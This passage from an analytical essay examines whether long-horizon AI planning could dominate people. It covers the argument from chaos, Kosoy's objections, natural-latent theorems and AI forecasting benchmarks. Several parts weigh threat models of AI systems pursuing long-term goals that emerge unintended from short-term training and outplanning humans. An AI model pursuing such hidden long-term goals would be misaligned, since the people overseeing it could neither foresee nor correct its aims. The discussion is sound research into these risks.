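2. Engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a system with long-term goals.
3. The available data and computation may limit a system's performance, so it could not improve without end by rewriting its own code.
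4. In reinforcement learning, the training signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows.
5. Developers will build powerful systems by training them on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word.
6. Such training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with the short-term objective or causally related to it.

The claim about reinforcement learning follows from arithmetic. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner gets through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, as rarely as Simon's watchmaker Tempus finished a watch. However, the chance of failure depends on the number of decisions, not the number of hours. An agent that has already mastered ten options of 100 steps each, each 99% reliable, completes the whole sequence 90% of the time. Barak, in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, observes that learning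 needs more "tricks" as the horizon grows, and options are one such trick. Since 2022, language-model agents have gone from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours, though not to strategies that take years.

In a comment on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy disputed the claim about goals. She pointed out that evolution selected only for genetic fitness, yet it produced creatures with many preferences unrelated to fitness. Training on short-term tasks might similarly produce an agent that does well on them for the sake of some other, long-term goal.

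The claim of diminishing returns matters most for planning. Barak and Edelman support it with weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin at first and then gradually lose their advantage. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that simple rules can answer and those that nobody can, because effort helps only with the questions in between. Finally, they cite a table of Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance examinations.

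| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman infer that long-term decisions demand less cognitive skill than medicine or law, even though chief executives of large firms earn about three times as much as doctors. The inference is weak. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests instead that firms have to accept lower scores because they also select leaders for qualities such as charisma. The table also shows that scores among chief executives rise with the size of the firm, which points the other way, since larger firms presumably require plans that involve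 more people and more time. A comparison among people is also weak evidence about systems whose abilities might lie far outside the human range.

### What a more precise measurement buys

The argument from chaos has a firmer basis. Suppose that a forecaster's error doubles every day. If the error starts at *e* and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, the forecast lasts

log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

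Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely adds log₂(1,000) days, or about ten, to the forecast. The next ten days require another factor of a thousand. Gaining 100 days would require about 10³⁰ times the original precision.

We can see why in a toy world whose weather depends on a long list of ones and zeros, chosen in advance by coin tosses. Each day the world removes the first digit from the list, and the day is wet if that digit is a one. A forecaster who has measured the first ten digits predicts ten days perfectly and can only guess after that. A measurement a thousand times more precise reveals ten more digits. The forecaster can't work out the unmeasured digits by thinking longer, because each came from a separate coin toss.

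Errors in the real atmosphere grow at varying rates. Vonich and Hakim (*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, 2025) trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues. Errors in that study's model doubled every five days, so making the initial error a thousand times smaller would add 50 days to the forecast. But meteorologists came to believe that errors in small weather features grow much faster and then spread to larger ones. If so, each improvement adds less than the one before. For example, if the first adds four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain never exceeds eight days.

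Vonich and Hakim challenge this view. They looked for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, its best forecasts during 2020. For each forecast, they compared the prediction with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times, the average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a set of 61 forecasts, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable after 33.

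No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather it is meant to predict. The adjustments also partly compensate for faults in GraphCast. Four days ahead, they reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in a different model. Small differences between two GraphCast forecasts still double about once a day, so the model is chaotic too. The experiment suggests that large weather patterns may be predictable for longer than two weeks, but it doesn't show how anyone could measure the atmosphere well enough to benefit. This version of GraphCast divides the world into cells one degree wide, so the result applies to a coarse description of the atmosphere that omits individual storms.

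### What stays predictable

In the toy world, nobody can predict whether day 500 will be wet. But over 1,000 days, the share of wet days will lie between 47% and 53% about 19 times in 20, and a forecaster can predict this without measuring anything. Climate is similar because the average temperature of a future July depends mostly on slow influences such as the seasons, the oceans and the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Some quantities hardly change, such as the total energy in a well-insulated building, which stays nearly the same however chaotically the air inside moves.

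This doesn't refute Barak and Edelman, who expect simple rules to work at long range. They argue that beyond some horizon, a sophisticated forecaster can't beat someone who just uses the historical average. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic systems, but adds that finding the right simple rule can be difficult. A sophisticated forecaster's remaining advantage may therefore be smaller than one would expect without being close to zero.

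Whether an AI would outplan people is also a different question from whether a limited agent can be near-maximizing. If no policy based on the same measurements can beat a simple rule, an agent that follows the rule already obtains nearly the best possible value. Chaos lowers that best value for everyone, and it can make it easier for an agent with little computing power to come close. The argument from chaos is therefore a reason to doubt that long-term AI would dominate people, but not a reason to think that limited agents must fall far short of the optimum.

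An agent can also reach a distant goal without forecasting far ahead if it can keep correcting its course. Suppose a delivery drone is one meter off its route and the deviation doubles every minute. After ten minutes without correction, it is more than a kilometer off. If it returns to within one meter of the route every minute, it is never more than two meters off, however long the flight. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided that they adjust their actions every day. It also notes that a pinball player can't plan beyond a few bounces but can try to keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. A planner can likewise prefer plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable.

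### Starting from the slow processes

Kosoy raised two objections to the argument from chaos. One is that the argument applies only to systems that stay within fixed bounds. Such a system tends to settle into a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on where it started, as the toy weather settles into half wet days and half dry. Resources and technology have no such bounds on any scale that matters now. Economic growth and technical progress have continued for a long time without settling down, and Kosoy thinks this leaves AI ample room to plan better than people do.

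Accumulation can make a total easier to predict than the daily amounts that compose it. Suppose a courier saves 10 a day on average, but the amount varies unpredictably from day to day with a standard deviation of 20. Nobody can be sure whether the courier will save or lose money next Tuesday. After 1,000 days, the expected total is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 630. The standard deviation is therefore about 6% of the expected amount, compared with 200% for a single day. This calculation assumes that the average stays at 10. When growth compounds, a small error in the estimated rate matters more as time passes. If two economies start at the same size, one that grows by 3% a year will be 2.7 times as large after a century as one that grows by 2%.

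Barak answered that one can separate the future into a component that follows a trend, which a fairly simple baseline predicts best, and a chaotic component that amounts to noise in the long run. He added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones, and referred to theorems from the analysis of Boolean functions, which are functions with yes/no inputs and outputs. Kosoy said she would look into these theorems but found the claim suspect unless he made it more rigorous.

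The savings example fits both positions. A simple rule predicts the total, as Barak expects. But a courier who finds a way to save 11 a day instead of 10 is 1,000 ahead after 1,000 days, and the gap keeps growing. If the improvement comes from better routes, it comes from short-term skill, which people could get from short-term AI. The same skill would also help an AI that followed a simple plan toward a long-term goal.

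Kosoy's other objection is that an agent can plan slow processes first and work back to the fast ones. Many processes run at once, some in fractions of a second and others over centuries. A fast process often settles into an equilibrium before a slower one has changed much, and the slower process responds mainly to that equilibrium. This is Simon's near-decomposability applied to time. For example, a delivery company might decide which cities it wants to serve in ten years, then which depots it has to build in the next three, then whom to hire this year. For the ten-year plan, the company needs to know the average number of deliveries a driver makes in a day, but not the traffic on any particular morning.

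Barak's next reply included a definition that bears on timescales, though he did not address them there. He would call a strategy purely long-term if no combination of progress on short-term measures could explain it. The delivery company's plan is not purely long-term, because anyone can check whether the depots are open and the drivers hired. People with short-term AI could follow such a plan as well as an autonomous AI could. The essay's evidence from Swedish executives does little to settle how much skill it takes to choose the slow targets.

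An agent also needs more than a prediction of a slow process to benefit from it. To improve the far future, the agent has to change something that lasts until then and that its goal depends on. Astronomers can predict that the sun will shine for billions of years, but this doesn't help a courier. Predicting something the agent can't change, such as winter, may still help it adapt, but only by letting it choose better actions during that winter.

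The slow quantities that an agent would most like to change are often the hardest to change, because whatever keeps them stable against chance events also weakens the effect of the agent's actions. Others may be trying to change them too. AI Impacts notes that people look for patterns in markets and respond to them. If everyone expects a share price to rise next year, they buy now, and the predictable rise disappears.

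### Summaries that different learners share

An agent that plans from slow to fast has to find the right slow variables. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to think it can. According to the hypothesis, distant parts of the world affect one another only through a few summary variables, and a wide range of learners, human or artificial, will come to use the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the second part. A *latent* is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. They call a latent *natural* for two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

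- **Mediation.** To an agent that knows the latent, neither part provides any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** An agent can work out the latent from either part alone.

In a container of gas at equilibrium, for example, a measurement of any sizable region gives the same temperature. An agent that knows this temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from the positions of those in another.

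The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Two parts of the world can share information only through the mediating latent, so that latent must contain anything an agent can learn from either part alone. A natural latent is therefore the smallest complete explanation of how the parts are related, and every other complete explanation includes it. If two agents each find a natural latent for the same parts, each can translate the other's into its own.

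Conversely, if Alice wants a guarantee that she can compute her latent from any mediating latent Bob might use, her latent must be computable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. This is because Bob might use a full description of either part as his latent.

The theorems' conclusions hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result.

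Their example of separate timescales is the most relevant to planning. Suppose that over some period, one component of a system almost certainly stays the same while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The stable component should then be an approximate natural latent between the start and end of the period. It contains everything about the starting state that helps predict the final state.

For the courier, the season plays this role. The bridge is open four mornings in five in summer and one in five in winter. If the season is the same for two months and the mornings are otherwise independent, the courier can infer the season almost with certainty from either month's record. Guessing "summer" when the bridge was open on more than half of 30 mornings, and "winter" otherwise, is wrong less than once in a thousand months. A guess from a single morning is wrong one time in five. The season is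 therefore nearly a natural latent between two months but not between two mornings.

It is also useful for decisions. A courier that knows the season but ignores the lamp takes the bridge road in summer and the ring road in winter. Compared with a courier that also reads the lamp, it loses 2.5 in summer and 3.1 in winter. Both losses are within the earlier margin of 5, so it is near-maximizing all year. This morning's lamp determines which road is best today, but a summary of what matters further ahead leaves it out because it has no bearing on next month.

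So natural summaries are natural for a particular purpose. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) makes the general point that an abstraction's quality depends on the questions it is used to answer. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems concern one kind of question, what can be inferred about one part of the world from another, and don't mention rewards or actions.

The theorems also don't guarantee that a natural latent exists. If two gauges agree four times in five, each is informative about the other, but no single fact can be read with certainty from each gauge on its own, so they have no exact natural latent. The proof also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the two parts and divide the world into those parts in the same way. Agents with limited computing power may do neither. Even when a natural latent exists, the theorems don't limit how much computation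 an agent needs to find it.

The empirical support is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain many concepts people can interpret, and that different networks seem to converge on similar internal representations. These findings suggest that learners often share concepts, but they don't show whether the shared concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy.

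The H-JEPA experiments of 2026 come closer to testing the idea about timescales. Their higher levels dropped details selectively only where the timescales were clearly separated, which fits the idea. But in one of the networks, unchanging scenery crowded out the robot arm. That scenery is an excellent natural latent between the start and end of a video, but it is useless for moving the arm.

### How far ahead AI forecasts are accurate

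AI forecasts of real events could provide a more direct test of Barak and Edelman's main claim. If they are right, the advantage of a sophisticated model over a simple rule should shrink as the horizon grows. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

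AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 results from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records, scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best language model 0.122, even when it could see the human crowd's forecast. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported an AI system whose accuracy on the same benchmark was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

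*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a score of 0.0225 for the experts and 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3. These numbers don't establish that the experts were ahead, because 0.0225 is the experts' median score on a question. Their mean, the usual form of the Brier score, was 0.1573.

Overall scores also combine questions about next week with questions about next year. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) separates predictions by the time left before the outcome. Language models and prediction markets both became more accurate as the outcome approached. Some models did better than the market at longer horizons, but the market overtook them near the end because its prices reflected breaking news sooner. The models' advantage at longer horizons doesn't necessarily contradict Barak and Edelman, because the market is itself a sophisticated forecaster and the comparison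 doesn't show how much either improved on a simple rule. The intervals, some as short as three hours, are also far shorter than those involved in a ten-year strategy.

A better baseline is the *base rate*, a constant forecast equal to how often events of that kind happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses it to judge models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Making the same comparison separately for events a week, a year and ten years away would directly test the claim of diminishing returns. To score today's models on ten-year forecasts, researchers would have to wait until 2036 or use past events whose outcomes the models may have seen in training.
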